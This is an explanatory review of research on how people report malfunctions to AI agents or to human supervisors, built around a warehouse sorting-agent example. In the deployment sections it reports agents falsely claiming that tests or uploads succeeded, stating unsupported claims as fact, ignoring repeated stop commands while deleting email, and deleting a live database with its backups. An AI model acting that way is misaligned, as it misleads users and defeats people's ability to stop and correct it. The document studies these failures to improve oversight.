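The clearest evidence that talking with an agent takes time from other work comes from a US Army experiment reported in *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022). In a simulation, 32 participants guarded the front of a building while a robot searched it. They watched the road and identified the people and vehicles that appeared. Whenever the robot spotted someone, it asked the participant to confirm who the person was and what they were doing, or to choose a correction from a menu.

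For 15 participants, the exchange ended there, which the researchers called a directive style. For the other 17, the robot reviewed the answer and then reported whether it agreed, which they called non-directive. Everyone did the task once with light traffic and once with heavy traffic. The results for spotting dangerous people were as follows:

| Measure | Light traffic, no reply | Light traffic, robot replies | Heavy traffic, no reply | Heavy traffic, robot replies |
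|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a dangerous person | 4.2 s | 4.0 s | 4.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Dangerous people correctly identified | 92.8% | 88.2% | 86.1% | 77.0% |

When traffic was heavy, participants whose robot replied took 50% longer to identify a dangerous person, but the reply made little difference to speed when traffic was light. Wright and colleagues suggest that the delay occurred because these participants had to keep checking the message window for the robot's final response. The robot's style did not affect how much participants trusted it, although the researchers had expected them to trust a robot less if it could disagree.

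The two-second gap in heavy traffic is the only difference between the two styles in the table that is statistically significant by the usual test, and it is one of many comparisons. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the study had low statistical power, and they relied on the size of the differences instead.

The experiment also can't show whether correcting the robot was worthwhile, because the corrections had no effect on what happened next. It does suggest that an agent's reply takes up a busy person's attention. A loader who is reading the sorting agent's explanation isn't watching the other bays, and the formula doesn't account for that lost attention.

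Messages from an agent can also help. *Can we talk?* (Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 24 people cleared coloured squares from a radar-like screen before the squares collided or reached the centre. Each person did the task with an agent that sent no messages, one that sent text, and one that spoke. Participants cleared an average of 13.74 squares a minute with the speaking agent, about 4 per cent more than the 13.25 they cleared without messages.

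The benefit depended on how the person and the agent divided the work. Text helped most when people chose the targets and the agent cleared them, raising the rate from 13.37 to 14.48. Messages did not help when the agent did everything and the person only supervised. Each of the four arrangements had only six people, and the analysis treated each person's ten one-minute samples as if they came from ten different people, so the small overall gain is less certain than reported.

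In this experiment, the agent gave warnings, acknowledgements and advice, but participants never replied, and nobody reported a malfunction. The experiment supports the idea that hearing from an agent can be useful and take little effort, but it doesn't show that complaining to one works.

When the agent suggested a strategy that was riskier but scored more points, participants followed the suggestion 53 per cent of the time in text and 75 per cent of the time by voice. If people are also more likely to believe an agent that says aloud that a fault is fixed, a loader could take longer to discover that it isn't. Bogg and colleagues did not test this.

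### When the message arrives but the agent hasn't read it

A message can reach an agent and still have no effect because the agent is busy. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) found this problem in teams of AI agents that each worked for a different person. In one of their four settings, the agents for 4, 8 or 16 simulated people had to agree on a joint food order or a booking. One person had a specific request, such as having only side dishes to leave more of the budget for everyone else. The agents could message each other, and one of them eventually placed the order.

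Nearly every team passed the request on to the agent that placed the order, but the request was often not in that agent's context (the text a model has available when it acts) when it ordered.

| What happened in teams that placed an order | Range across four AI models |
|---|---|
| Someone sent the request to the agent that placed the order | 94–99% |
| The request was in that agent's context when it placed the order | 47–67% |
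| The order honoured the request, when it was in context | 56–68% |
| The order honoured the request, when it was not in context | 19–36% |

Part of the cause was how the software delivered messages. An agent received a message only at the start of its next turn, and a single turn could include many actions. The agent could therefore place the order while the request waited in a queue.

The researchers tried a simple fix, making the ordering system refuse an order while the agent placing it had unread messages. When they reran previously failed cases with this guard, the agents honoured the request in 73.1 per cent of reruns for Claude Opus 5 and 62.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Reruns without the guard succeeded 45.5 and 30.3 per cent of the time, so the guard itself added around 30 percentage points for each model. Allowing only a designated lead agent to place the order did about as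 well as a plain rerun.

These messages were requests from one agent to another, not malfunction reports from people, so the percentages don't measure how often an agent would miss a complaint. The same delay could easily occur in the warehouse, though. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the sorting agent handles parcels in five-minute batches and reads its messages only between batches. A complaint that arrives at a random moment then waits two and a half minutes on average. This raises the average time spent with the agent from 40 seconds to 190, which is longer than the whole fix takes when a human handles it. Going to the agent first would therefore be slower on average even if the agent could repair every fault.

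People put off replying too. Wright and colleagues describe an earlier study in which some people guiding a robot remotely finished what they were doing before answering its questions. But a person may notice an urgent tone or a raised voice and stop, which an agent can't do if it reads messages only between turns.

Even when the request was in context, the order failed to reflect it in roughly a third to almost half of cases. The same study included a clinic where agents had to find urgent appointments for patients whose details arrived over several calls. In 57 per cent of the cases where Claude Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient in time, the agent handling the case had all the facts about the urgency by its last action. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* collects other incidents in which an agent received a user's objection and carried on regardless.

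Whether messaging helped depended on the setting. When agents shared a limited computing budget, Claude Opus 5 teams achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result with messages and 7 per cent without. In the clinic, the same model successfully rebooked patients in 81.0 per cent of cases without messages and 69.5 per cent with them. The clinic's agents could all read shared patient notes and a shared calendar, so they had another way to learn what they needed. By analogy, a loader might do better to mark bay 6 as faulty on a board that the agent checks before every parcel than to talk to the agent. Paliskara and colleagues did not test anything like this for malfunctions.

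### Misread complaints and faults out of reach

An agent can read a complaint and still misunderstand it. "York parcels in bay 6" is a report, but it could also be an instruction. If the sorting agent takes it as an instruction, it will send more York parcels to bay 6, and the loader's report will have made the problem worse. An agent that has already misread one instruction may well misread the next. The calculation above treats agent failures as the cases where talking to the agent works best. That is probably true, but talking is less likely to fix a failure in the agent's understanding of language.

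In the drone experiments, when the pilot kept adjusting the altitude for the wrong target, photographers could overcome the problem by repeating the correct altitude. Each repetition took time and was not guaranteed to work.

*Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that being ready to repair a misunderstanding quickly could be better than trying to be fully accurate the first time. A loader might do well to send a rough message, watch what the agent does with the next parcel, and correct it if necessary. This works only if the agent's response is visible within seconds. If the loader has to wait for the next York parcel to come down the belt, a careful first message is better.

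*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* describes a comparison of three ways to recover when a conversational agent doesn't understand someone: the agent adapts to the person's wording, the person adapts to the agent's, or both adjust. People most liked sharing the effort and least liked having to adapt by themselves. The study asked what people preferred, and the quickest method may be a different one. Still, a loader who has to learn the agent's vocabulary during a malfunction has a good reason to give up and go to the shift lead.

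Reporting a fault to an agent doesn't help if the agent understands the report but can't act on it. The warehouse example assumes that the agent has a one-in-ten chance of fixing a system fault, but the real chance depends on what the agent can access. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* describes experiments in which a person noticed that the measurements were falling on a grid with steps of 0.05 mm, although the settings allowed steps as small as 0.01 mm. The person had seen only this symptom, but reported it to the agents, and one of them corrected the underlying software. The person, not an agent, fixed the process that connected the agents to the equipment.

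The distinction between agent failures and system faults is only a rough guide to whether telling the agent will help. An agent with access to its own code and settings may be able to repair many software faults in the system it runs on. But it can't repair a fault that has cut it off from its equipment, or one that needs a person to do something physical, such as wiping a lens.

The same experiments show another advantage of telling the agent first. The person sometimes had the facts wrong, and the agent could correct them. When the person said the team had not yet collected any data, the lead agent pointed to files on the disk. A loader who is mistaken about where York parcels should go today could learn this from the agent in a few seconds, without calling the shift lead over. The calculation leaves out this benefit because it assumes there is a malfunction to fix.

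### When the human hears late

Customer service has the same structure as the warehouse problem. A customer can try a chatbot, which answers immediately but may fail, or wait for a person. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, tested this choice in experiments. In the first, they analysed the decisions of 597 people, who each chose 33 times between two options. One was a wait followed by a live agent who always solved the problem. The other was a chatbot with no wait and a known chance of success, between 25 and 75 per cent. If the chatbot failed, the participant then had to wait for a live agent. Participants sat through three of their choices in real time, so a poor choice made them wait longer.

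People chose the chatbot more often when it was faster or more reliable, but less often than they should have if their only goal was to save time. When the chatbot was faster on average, the share who chose it fell short of that standard by 10 to 70 percentage points.

The shortfall in chatbot use came mainly from what Kagan and colleagues call "gatekeeper aversion", a reluctance to start with someone who may have to pass you on. It combined a dislike of uncertain waits with a dislike of transfers. A dislike of machines wasn't the main reason. The shortfall remained when the researchers offered two unnamed options, and when a chatbot and a live agent worked in exactly the same way, about half of people (56 of 113) chose the live agent. Knowing that the first stage was a chatbot reduced its use further, but only when the waits were longer.

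If people in teams behave the same way, they may go to a supervisor when the agent would have been quicker, and the delay would come from avoiding the agent rather than talking to it. In the interviews about generative AI at work, however, people often tried the AI before asking a colleague. This could be because the customers knew the odds of success and had to wait in either case, whereas an office worker can usually ask the AI without committing to anything and may feel awkward about interrupting a person.

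Skipping the agent can also be sensible when meeting a deadline matters more than the average time to a fix. In the warehouse example, going to the agent first about a misread instruction takes 40 seconds four times out of five and 160 seconds the rest of the time. This is faster on average than going straight to the shift lead. But if the truck leaves in 150 seconds, a loader who tries the agent first misses it one time in five, while one who goes straight to the shift lead always makes it.

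Kagan and colleagues also surveyed 400 people about real customer service. Chatbots had solved 34 to 42 per cent of their problems, compared with 79 to 87 per cent for human agents. These figures are a poor estimate of what a sorting agent could fix, because they come from people's recollections of consumer chatbots, many of which were probably much weaker than current agents. Human agents also failed to solve some problems, so the example is optimistic in assuming that the shift lead always gets the problem fixed within two minutes.

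The delay also depends on how the agent hands the problem over to a person. According to *Customer Service Operations* (2026), a failed chatbot conversation often ends in a "cold" transfer, where the customer has to start again with a person. In a "warm" transfer, the person already has the details. In the warehouse figures, trying the agent first took 148 seconds on average for a faulty scanner. If every failed attempt also adds 30 seconds of repeated explanation, the average rises to 175. If the agent instead passes on a record showing that the scanner has been reading York labels as Leeds, and this cuts the human fix from 120 seconds to 60, the average falls to 94. That is quicker than going straight to the shift lead, even though the agent fixes almost none of these faults itself.

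Much of the delay comes from telling one recipient after the other. If the loader could alert the shift lead with a single tap and then message the agent, the human fix would start immediately. The average time to a fix would be 56 seconds for a misread instruction and 112 for a faulty scanner, both shorter than with either option in the table. However, the shift lead would set off unnecessarily in four out of five cases of a misread instruction. If that happened several times a day, the shift lead might start to ignore the alerts.

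### What fluent language changes

Many of these findings come from studies of agents that could barely hold a conversation. The pilot in the drone experiments used a restricted vocabulary, and participants had sheets of suggested phrases for talking to it. Participants in the Army study could correct the robot only through a menu, where one of the options was always right. The agent in the radar task spoke prepared sentences and could not receive replies. In most of the customer service experiments, people clicked through prompts instead of describing a problem in their own words.

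Agents that understand ordinary language should remove some of the delay these designs caused. People no longer have to memorise phrases or search a menu for the closest match, and an agent that is unsure what "York is in bay 6" means can ask. It may also be able to explain what its data show, which would help the loader identify a scanner fault sooner. The drone results in particular probably overstate how many times someone would have to repeat a correction today.

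The agents in *Worse Together* ran on 2026 models that write fluently, but they still acted before reading the messages others had sent them. That delay came from when the software delivered messages, so better language wouldn't remove it. A fluent agent also can't clean a scanner, and the shift lead still won't know about the problem unless someone tells them. Replies take attention to read however well they are written, and fluent agents often write longer ones.

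Fluency might even make false reassurance worse. In the food-order and booking setting, more than half of the teams running on the two Claude models stated as fact at least one claim about a person that the agent's information didn't support. Claude Opus 5 judged the claims, including those from its own teams, and the researchers did not check its verdicts against human ones. The claims also concerned people's preferences and circumstances rather than repairs. Still, an agent that states an invented preference as fact could plausibly also report that bay 6 is sorted when it isn't. By contrast, the clumsy pilot in the drone task gave a photographer little reason to assume that a message had got through until the aircraft turned around.

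## What do real deployments show about who catches and reports errors?

Some people now do real work with agents that converse fluently, and the software often saves every message. Researchers can see from these logs who first reported a problem, which few of the laboratory studies recorded.

### A scientist and five agents

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* gives the most detailed record. At Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, one scientist directed a team of AI agents through three experiments that took more than 50 hours in all. The team mapped thin films of tiny particles by firing X-rays at one spot after another, using the results so far to choose each next spot.

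A lead agent turned the scientist's goals into tasks for four specialists. One operated the instrument, one analysed the X-ray patterns, one decided where to measure next, and one produced live plots and reports. The scientist could write to any of them in ordinary language, and sent 16 to 19 per cent of the messages in each experiment.

Afterwards, an AI model searched the transcripts for corrections, meaning messages that showed an earlier claim or action to be wrong. It tried to link each correction to the message that introduced the error, the message in which someone first caught it, and the message that reported the fix. A link counted only if it passed at least two of three automated checks. A human checker accepted 18 of the 21 chains of linked messages they examined, and two models from another company accepted 84 and 79 per cent of all 392 chains.

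This method counts an error as caught only when it is pointed out in a message, so most of the catches count as reports. Many concerned minor errors. Between 32 and 41 per cent of the corrections needed no repair, because someone had only misread a result or made a mistaken claim about a setting.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Corrections involving two or more participants | 61% | 68% | 59% |
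| Specialists' errors caught by the scientist | 3 of 24 (12%) | 8 of 64 (12%) | 15 of 57 (26%) |
| Specialists' errors caught by the lead agent | 12 of 24 (50%) | 31 of 64 (48%) | 23 of 57 (40%) |
| Specialists' errors caught by the agent that made them | 8 of 24 (33%) | 14 of 64 (22%) | 17 of 57 (30%) |
| Lead agent's errors caught by the scientist | 12 of 53 (23%) | 4 of 73 (5%) | 11 of 64 (17%) |
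| Fixes made by the scientist | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Between 59 and 68 per cent of corrections involved two or more participants, but agents count as participants, and most of these shared corrections happened between agents. The published counts imply that the scientist played no part in at least 31 of the 53 shared corrections in the first experiment, 88 of 110 in the second and 52 of 85 in the third.

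The agents also caught 19 of the scientist's own 21 mistakes. The scientist's mistakes included giving the wrong data folder and giving a value that was off by a factor of ten.

The audit could only count errors that somebody caught, so the share of the specialists' errors that the scientist caught is not a detection rate. If the specialists had made another 24 errors in the first experiment that nobody mentioned, the scientist would have caught 3 of 48, or about 6 per cent, but the published figure would still be 12 per cent.

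The rise to 26 per cent in the third experiment is also hard to interpret. It comes from seven or eight extra catches, and the task, the software version and the scientist's experience with the team all changed between experiments. Memory may have affected the results of the second experiment, when the lead agent could hold less text at once and the software had to condense its history 21 times. The specialists caught 43 of the lead agent's 73 errors in that experiment, often by correcting what it had said about their programs.

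### What the scientist could see

The scientist often caught errors that showed up in the results rather than in the code. The scientist noticed on the live plots that the measurements had drifted towards areas where the particles were packed in the wrong pattern. The scientist also saw that the analysis reported orientations where the data had no valid peak, and questioned an odd value that the lead agent then found had come from the wrong X-ray image.

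The 0.05 mm grid case shows why the agents could miss such problems. The lead agent had correctly confirmed that the minimum step was set to 0.01 mm, but the software wasn't applying the setting. The scientist could tell this from where the points fell on the plot.

An agent might also have caught these errors, since agents can inspect plots. In one case, the analyst agent's first script missed a faint peak, and the agent then located it by inspecting the plot, but the scientist had to point out the peak first. Knowing what a physically sensible result looks like seems to have mattered at least as much as being able to see the plot.

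Once someone had caught an error, the agent that made it usually fixed it. Of the errors that were fixed across the three experiments, the specialists fixed 80 of their own 97, and the lead agent fixed 70 of its own 99. This is encouraging for anyone who tells an agent about its own mistake, but these agents had written much of the code themselves and could edit it. The scientist fixed only one error because their role was to direct the agents, so that count is little evidence of whether people can repair such errors.

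Changes that the scientist asked for, such as a new search area, took a median of 22 minutes from the request to the first measurement under the new settings. The study gives no comparable figure for how quickly error reports led to fixes.

### Programmers and their coding agents

Logs from programmers cover far more people, though each usually worked alone with an agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that programmers had agreed to share. In sessions with the most common agent, Claude Code, users pushed back after about 46 per cent of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns.

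Pushback here includes corrections, rejections and failure reports. People can correct something without saying that anything went wrong, so the share of prompts that led to a failure report is probably below 46 per cent.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions, some from an earlier release of the same collection, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. They found a resolution in the log for only 9 per cent of these episodes. Some of the other 91 per cent may also have been resolved, since people are more likely to complain about a failure than to confirm that it has gone away.

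Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91 per cent, the developer took over in 6 per cent, and the agent corrected itself in 3 per cent. The last figure doesn't show how often coding agents catch their own errors, because the study included an episode only if the developer had objected. It left out bugs that an agent noticed and fixed before anyone commented. In the X-ray audit, which counted errors regardless of who caught them, the lead agent caught between 36 and 58 per cent of its own.

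In 23 per cent of the episodes in the logs, the agent misreported the state of its own work, like the sorting agent that wrongly tells the loader that bay 6 is fixed. For instance, some agents said that a test or an upload had succeeded when the next message showed that it hadn't. Episodes of all kinds became less frequent per message between February 2025 and April 2026, but false reports made up a growing share of them.

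These logs don't include errors that people correct without reporting them. For example, a developer who spots a small bug may just fix it in the editor. Tang and colleagues point out that this affects some errors more than others. People tend to object when an agent ignores an explicit instruction, but often fix a minor coding slip without comment. The logs therefore probably overstate how common annoying errors are relative to errors that are easy to fix.

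Another approach is to search conversations for failures that drew no reaction. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) labels a failure "invisible" if the user did not catch it or did not react to it. This captures some of the failures that the pushback studies leave out, but it groups people who never noticed a problem with people who noticed and said nothing. A transcript alone usually isn't enough to tell them apart.

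### Failures that became public

Some failures attract enough attention to enter a public database. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* draws on two such databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. The researchers searched for the names of 98 agent products, records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates.

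The researchers then read the news reports behind each candidate and dropped 255, leaving 695 incidents. The dropped candidates did not involve a real agent, involved no actual failure or harm, or involved harm that did not arise between the agent and the people who used or encountered it. The researchers also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. If the rest of those records are similar, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of all eligible incidents in the two databases.

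The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could belong to several. They also coded how much the agent did on its own. With low autonomy, the user took part at every step, while with high autonomy the agent led and the user delegated, approved or watched. Three of the 12 kinds bear most directly on reporting:

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
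|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Someone could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or hand over to a human, but did not regain control | 42 | 25 | 17 |

Someone must eventually have noticed each of the 152 undetected failures for it to be recorded, and that person was often outside the team. The consulting firm Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to the Australian government with invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, which an academic outside the firm identified after publication. In another case, an agent on the app-building service Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in, and more than 170 apps went live with the flaw.

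Sometimes even a prompt report would come too late to prevent the damage. One coding agent deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds.

The 42 failed interventions are the closest examples in these records of people telling an agent that something is wrong, without effect. Among the 25 with low autonomy, the most common pattern was that the agent carried on, or got worse, after the user objected. For example, Replika users said the companion chatbot kept making sexual advances after they had rejected them. The study doesn't report how many of the 25 followed this pattern.

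When agents had high autonomy, people more often failed to stop a process that was already running. A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent delete her email in bulk. From her phone, she repeatedly told it to stop, but it kept going, and she lost more than 200 messages before she could get to her computer and shut the process down. At an Australian telecoms company, a bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. People who regained control generally had to do so from outside the conversation with the agent.

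Some of the people harmed had no way to contact the agent. One agent, while testing what it could do with a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waiting list and could not put them back. That member had never dealt with the agent or its user, and could only have complained to the gym.

### What the records leave out

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters that a malfunction must pass before it appears in a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up that report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the malfunctions that reached each filter passed it, only one in 64 would appear in the database. The York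 parcels would probably fail the fourth filter, since nobody outside the warehouse would hear about them.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, dramatic harm to an English-speaking individual with resources is also much more likely to get through the filters than slow, diffuse harm to people in a remote place. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. Only 123 named volunteers supplied 84 per cent of all submissions to the AI Incident Database. In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), one prolific contributor said they stopped looking for more articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

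The worst bias for studying reporting comes from what counts as an incident. If the loader reports the misrouted parcels at once and the shift lead fixes the scanner before the truck leaves, the malfunction causes no harm and gets no news coverage. The databases therefore tend to leave out malfunctions that were reported successfully and overrepresent those where reporting failed. The 42 failed interventions show that telling an agent can fail, and some of the ways it fails, but not how often.

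Companies hold much better records than the public databases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can collect detailed data about their own systems, while the public databases mostly hold high-level descriptions. A few laws now require some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but they are unlikely to cover minor errors such as a misrouted parcel.

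Controlled experiments avoid the problem of missing cases, because the experimenter decides when each malfunction happens. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about failure rates in general: calculating one requires either tests with known errors or logs of near misses. The sources of evidence compare as follows:

| Evidence | Malfunctions that nobody mentioned | Where the fault lay | Who was studied |
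|---|---|---|---|
| Drone experiments | Known from the script | Known from the script | 22 teams in the main study, with a person imitating the agent |
| X-ray transcripts | Missing | Reconstructed from messages, code and edits | One scientist with one team of agents |
| Coding logs | Missing | Unclear in 27% of episodes | Volunteers, mostly working alone with an agent |
| Public incidents | Missing unless someone discovers them later | Depends on what the press found out | Whoever attracted attention |

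The experiments gain this knowledge by being less realistic. Participants lose very little when a simulated drone misses a photograph, and a scripted pilot can't unexpectedly spot its own mistake. The deployments involved real work, and the agents' replies depended on what people told them. But the people in the logs had few choices about whom to tell. The scientist could choose between the lead agent and a specialist, and most of the programmers could tell only the agent they were working with. Neither set of logs can show whether people would have preferred to tell a colleague or a supervisor.

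The X-ray study also had only one scientist, so we cannot separate what people in that role tend to catch from that person's habits. More hours of transcripts from the same team would not fix this. Another scientist might have checked the plots twice as often and caught far more of the specialists' errors, or trusted the agents and caught almost none.

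## What helps reports come sooner and reach the right recipient?

Logs and incident databases contain many reports that failed, but nobody varied the conditions to find out what would have made them succeed. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) gave teams in the drone task different kinds of training before the pilot and its equipment began to fail. Some results matched their predictions, but neither kind of training helped teams overcome the malfunctions it was meant for.

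### Training before anything fails

Thirty teams took part, each with two participants and a hidden experimenter as the pilot. Every team watched 30 minutes of slides, flew a 40-minute practice mission and then flew five more missions. The first of the five had no malfunctions, and the other four had two each. Bhatti's figures on who sent information to whom appear to come from the same experiment.

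Ten teams received coordination training, which aimed to make people share information before a teammate had to ask. The training slides explained what each teammate could see. During practice, the pilot sent or requested key facts after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60.

Another ten teams received calibration training, which aimed to give people realistic expectations of the pilot. Their slides described it as "still in development" and prone to mistakes, with instructions to be persistent with it. During practice the pilot responded late, and a researcher prompted participants to send their message again. The last ten, the control group, learned only the basic task.

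Johnson and colleagues had compared the three best and three worst teams in an earlier experiment. That comparison led them to expect coordination training to help with system faults, where someone has to pass on missing figures quickly, and calibration training to help with agent failures, where someone has to keep correcting the pilot. The results, compared with the control group, were as follows:

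| Outcome | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| System faults overcome | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Agent failures overcome | More | No improvement |
| Information sent for each request made | More | No clear difference |
| Efficiency at photographing targets | Better | No clear difference |
| Trust in the pilot at the end, from one question | No clear difference | Higher |
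| Trust in the pilot, from eight questions | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Coordination training was designed to help teams handle system faults, but it helped with agent failures instead. The benefit was statistically significant, but each group faced only 30 agent failures, so a few different outcomes could have changed that result. The gain in efficiency was small, with training explaining about 1 per cent of the variation in the scores. The analysis also appears to treat about a thousand targets as independent, although they came from 30 teams.

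None of this shows that reports came sooner. The researchers recorded whether a team overcame each malfunction within a time limit, usually seven minutes, so a team that spoke up after ten seconds could get the same score as one that waited five minutes.

In one of the agent failures, a staged cyber-attack like the one Lematta studied, a participant had to report the malfunction by alerting "intelligence" within ten minutes. But the analysis combined this failure with two others in which the pilot misunderstood its teammates, so we don't know whether either kind of training made people more likely to escalate.

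Johnson and colleagues suggest that coordination training didn't help with system faults because teams rehearsed only routine exchanges. When the photographer's link to the pilot failed, the photographer had to send messages through the navigator, which no one had practised. They point to perturbation training, which deliberately disrupts a team's normal coordination and has prepared all-human teams for unfamiliar conditions. A warehouse could similarly switch off the chat with the sorting agent for ten minutes and let the loader find another way to get a parcel rerouted. This would let people practise choosing a recipient, but the benefit Johnson and colleagues measured was in resolving malfunctions.

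After calibration training, trust in the pilot declined less on the single-question measure, even though the pilot failed just as often for every group. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust. It could equally mean that people had learned to excuse the failures, especially since the trained participants handled them no better than the control group. People who expect an agent to malfunction may notice more of its mistakes but report fewer, because a mistake everyone expects hardly seems worth mentioning.

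The drone task may also have hidden some of the value of this training. Only the pilot could change the aircraft's course, so participants had to persist with the pilot or give up. A loader who knows the sorting agent's weaknesses can decide to go to the shift lead instead.

### Agents that announce their own faults

If an agent announces its own fault, nobody has to notice the symptom or be willing to mention it. Two of the system faults in the training experiment came with an announcement. A photographer whose link to the pilot had failed saw an error message each time they tried to write to it, and a pilot that had lost its flight data asked its teammates for the figures. Every team got these announcements, so the experiment can't show how much they helped.

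Researchers have tested some announcements with people, including the sound and light signals in Honig and Oron-Gilad's review. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* proposes a fuller design but doesn't test it. Its example is a robot that sorts radioactive waste inside a sealed box, where poor visibility makes it hard to see what went wrong, either directly or on camera.

The proposed design has four parts. A description of the task defines what counts as an error, and the robot supplies data from its sensors. Software compares the data with the description to detect errors. An interface alerts people to these errors and lets them report any that the robot has missed. Depending on the error, the robot could speak, show a warning on a screen, write to a log, or push back against a remote operator's controls.

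One argument for this design is that if a robot fails at 5 per cent of tasks and then fails to recover from 5 per cent of those failures, only 0.25 per cent of tasks end badly. This assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the robot and the people around it notice only half, the other half get no attempt at recovery, and about 2.6 per cent of tasks end badly, more than ten times as many. Even a robot that recovers well therefore depends heavily on someone noticing its errors.

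Announcements are likely to work better for system faults, such as a stopped data feed, than for agent failures, which the agent often can't detect. People who get used to announcements may also assume nothing is wrong when they hear none, and so notice fewer of the malfunctions the agent can't detect.

### Alerts before a task fails

An alert can also warn people about a failure that hasn't happened yet. *An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system for robots that search a disaster area. The robots spend long periods out of radio contact, so supervisors must give them complicated instructions in advance, such as where to explore, when to meet another robot and when to rescue one that has broken down.

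Supervisors first list the situations they want to avoid. Whenever a robot returns with new information, the software simulates the rest of the mission many times and issues an alert if any of those situations occurs in more than a set share of the simulations. In one test, a robot's breakdown reduced another robot's chance of making it to a planned meeting by up to 41 per cent, depending on where and when the breakdown happened, and a supervisor under pressure could easily miss that connection.

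Some of these alerts would warn people about their own mistakes. In another test, the supervisor told a robot to rescue any disabled robot nearby but forgot to add "which has not been helped yet". After a failed rescue, the robot could keep returning to the same disabled robot. This happened in about three of 20,000 ordinary simulations, an estimated probability of 0.00015. The researchers got a similar estimate, 0.00013, from only 500 simulations by forcing the breakdowns and failed rescues that lead to the loop and adjusting for how rare those events are.

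The software can sometimes give a definite answer without simulating anything. For example, if a robot has moved on to a third area and nothing in its instructions can send it back to the second, it won't rescue a robot stuck there. The supervisor then knows to send another robot.

Al-Hussaini and colleagues tested the alerts only in simulation and left a study with people and the choice of thresholds for later. The alerts are meant to help people notice problems, and they also help people locate them because each alert identifies a particular robot and task. But they can't cover situations that nobody thought to list.

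The threshold matters because malfunctions are usually rare compared with normal work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sorting agent handles 2,000 parcels a day and misroutes ten. An alert system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest produces about 49 alerts a day, about 40 of them false. A stricter threshold might catch only six and wrongly flag 0.2 per cent. The loader would then get about ten alerts, six of them genuine, but no warning of the other four misrouted parcels.

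*Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* warns that too many reports or false flags can lead people to ignore automated reports. In a warehouse, a stricter threshold for sending alerts could therefore lead to more repairs even though it catches fewer malfunctions. Whether it does depends on how many alerts the loader actually checks, which designers would have to measure on site.

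### Showing where the fault lies

A loader who sees a warning such as "sorting error" knows that something is wrong but not whom to tell, because the same symptom can need different responses. In the waste-sorting example, a robot arm may drift out of position because of electrical noise, a failed motor or a mistake by a remote operator. The arm can correct a little drift by itself, but a failed motor needs a technician.

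An interface could help by showing the agent's input next to its action. In the warehouse, a screen above bay 6 might show each parcel's scanned destination and the instruction that sent it there. The loader could then tell a misread label from a misread instruction without searching the agent's record while a truck waits.

This display would work even when the agent hadn't detected a fault, because it presents evidence instead of a diagnosis. The same approach might have helped in the X-ray experiments, where the setting was correct but the software wasn't applying it. A screen showing both the requested and the actual distance between measurements would have exposed the mismatch.

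Both displays are untested illustrations. They help people locate the fault and so choose a recipient, but they could also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. If the screen fails and shows an old scan, the loader may confidently send the shift lead to clean a scanner that works. Extra information also takes longer to read, which could slow down a loader who only needed to know that the bay had a problem.

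### A named owner and a route

Even a correct diagnosis doesn't help if nobody has the job of acting on it. An organisation can name an owner for each agent, a person who receives reports about it and has the authority to stop it.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a possible model. It interprets a code for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which asks them to allocate four responsibilities: risk ownership, oversight, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code also asks them to give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. It doesn't cover a warehouse that merely uses an agent, but a warehouse could divide the work in a similar way:

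| Responsibility | Who might hold it | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Shift lead | Receive reports, stop the agent, call maintenance |
| Oversight | Operations manager | Make sure every shift has an owner with enough time and authority |
| Support and monitoring | Technician | Watch the logs and help to find the source |
| Assurance | Someone outside the warehouse team | Check whether past reports led to repairs |

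The reporting route could fit on a card at each bay, with names and contact details for the owner and a deputy. The card could also cover when the loader should try the agent first and when to stop trying, for example if the next York parcel still goes to bay 6. The report would need only what the loader saw, where and when, and what the agent had recorded. The loader could choose whether to add a guess at the cause.

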